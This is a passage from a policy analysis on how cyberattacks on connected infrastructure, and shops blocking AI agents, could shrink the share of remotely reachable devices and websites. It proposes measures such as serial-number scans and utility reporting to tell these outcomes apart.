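The 0.8 percent estimate assumes that attacks hit one town at a time, but the October attack on French supermarkets hit hundreds of sites in one night. An individual shop or town has little reason to consider the risk of many sites being hit at once, but a government does. Governments sometimes give up useful technology after a disaster, as Germany did when it shut eight nuclear reactors within months of the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. A cyberattack that left a city without heat in January could lead a government to order systems disconnected even if no cost comparison justified it.

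Old equipment may also be impossible to secure. Mynavi News reports that researchers at Midnight Blue, a Dutch security company, found six serious flaws in the Danfoss controller in about an hour, by hand, without AI. The maker's November update did not fix them. If AI makes such searches routine, owners of older devices may have to isolate or replace them.

The reachable share of websites could shrink even without a disaster, because a shop can block agents at any time if it thinks they will reduce its advertising revenue or drive away customers. The Power Ventures decision suggests that American courts may support the shop.

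The argument for growth seems stronger for connected equipment, because connecting it already saves money, while the disaster it might cause is still hypothetical. The argument is weaker for exposed controllers, since owners can reduce the exposure and give up very little. Access for third-party programs is harder to predict, because each shop or platform can easily change its policy.

### What would distinguish them

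A useful study of exposure would track the same controllers by serial number from a month before the next attack to a year after it. If most disappear from scans and don't return, owners are disconnecting them. If they return within six months, as the Israeli devices may have done, the attack scared owners only temporarily. Scans miss controllers behind VPNs, so they can't show whether remote control itself has declined.

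Utilities would have to report whether their equipment can be operated remotely. State inspectors already survey American community water systems every three to five years, and could ask whether staff can start the pumps from outside the plant. If utilities that disconnected from the internet hire more operators, they probably intend to stay disconnected, whereas spending on gateways and VPNs would suggest that they plan to reconnect.

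A law limiting remote control by anyone, including domestic companies, would be a sign that the reachable share of inverters and cars will stop growing. One example would be a requirement that rooftop solar systems work without any maker's server. The share could keep growing under rules like Lithuania's, which change who sends the commands.

The outcome of the Amazon case matters less for third-party programs than what large shops do next. If Amazon wins and then offers approved agents a paid interface, programs will be able to buy more than they can now, on Amazon's terms. If it wins and keeps agents out, a program may be able to read the price of a box of paper but still need a person to click "buy".
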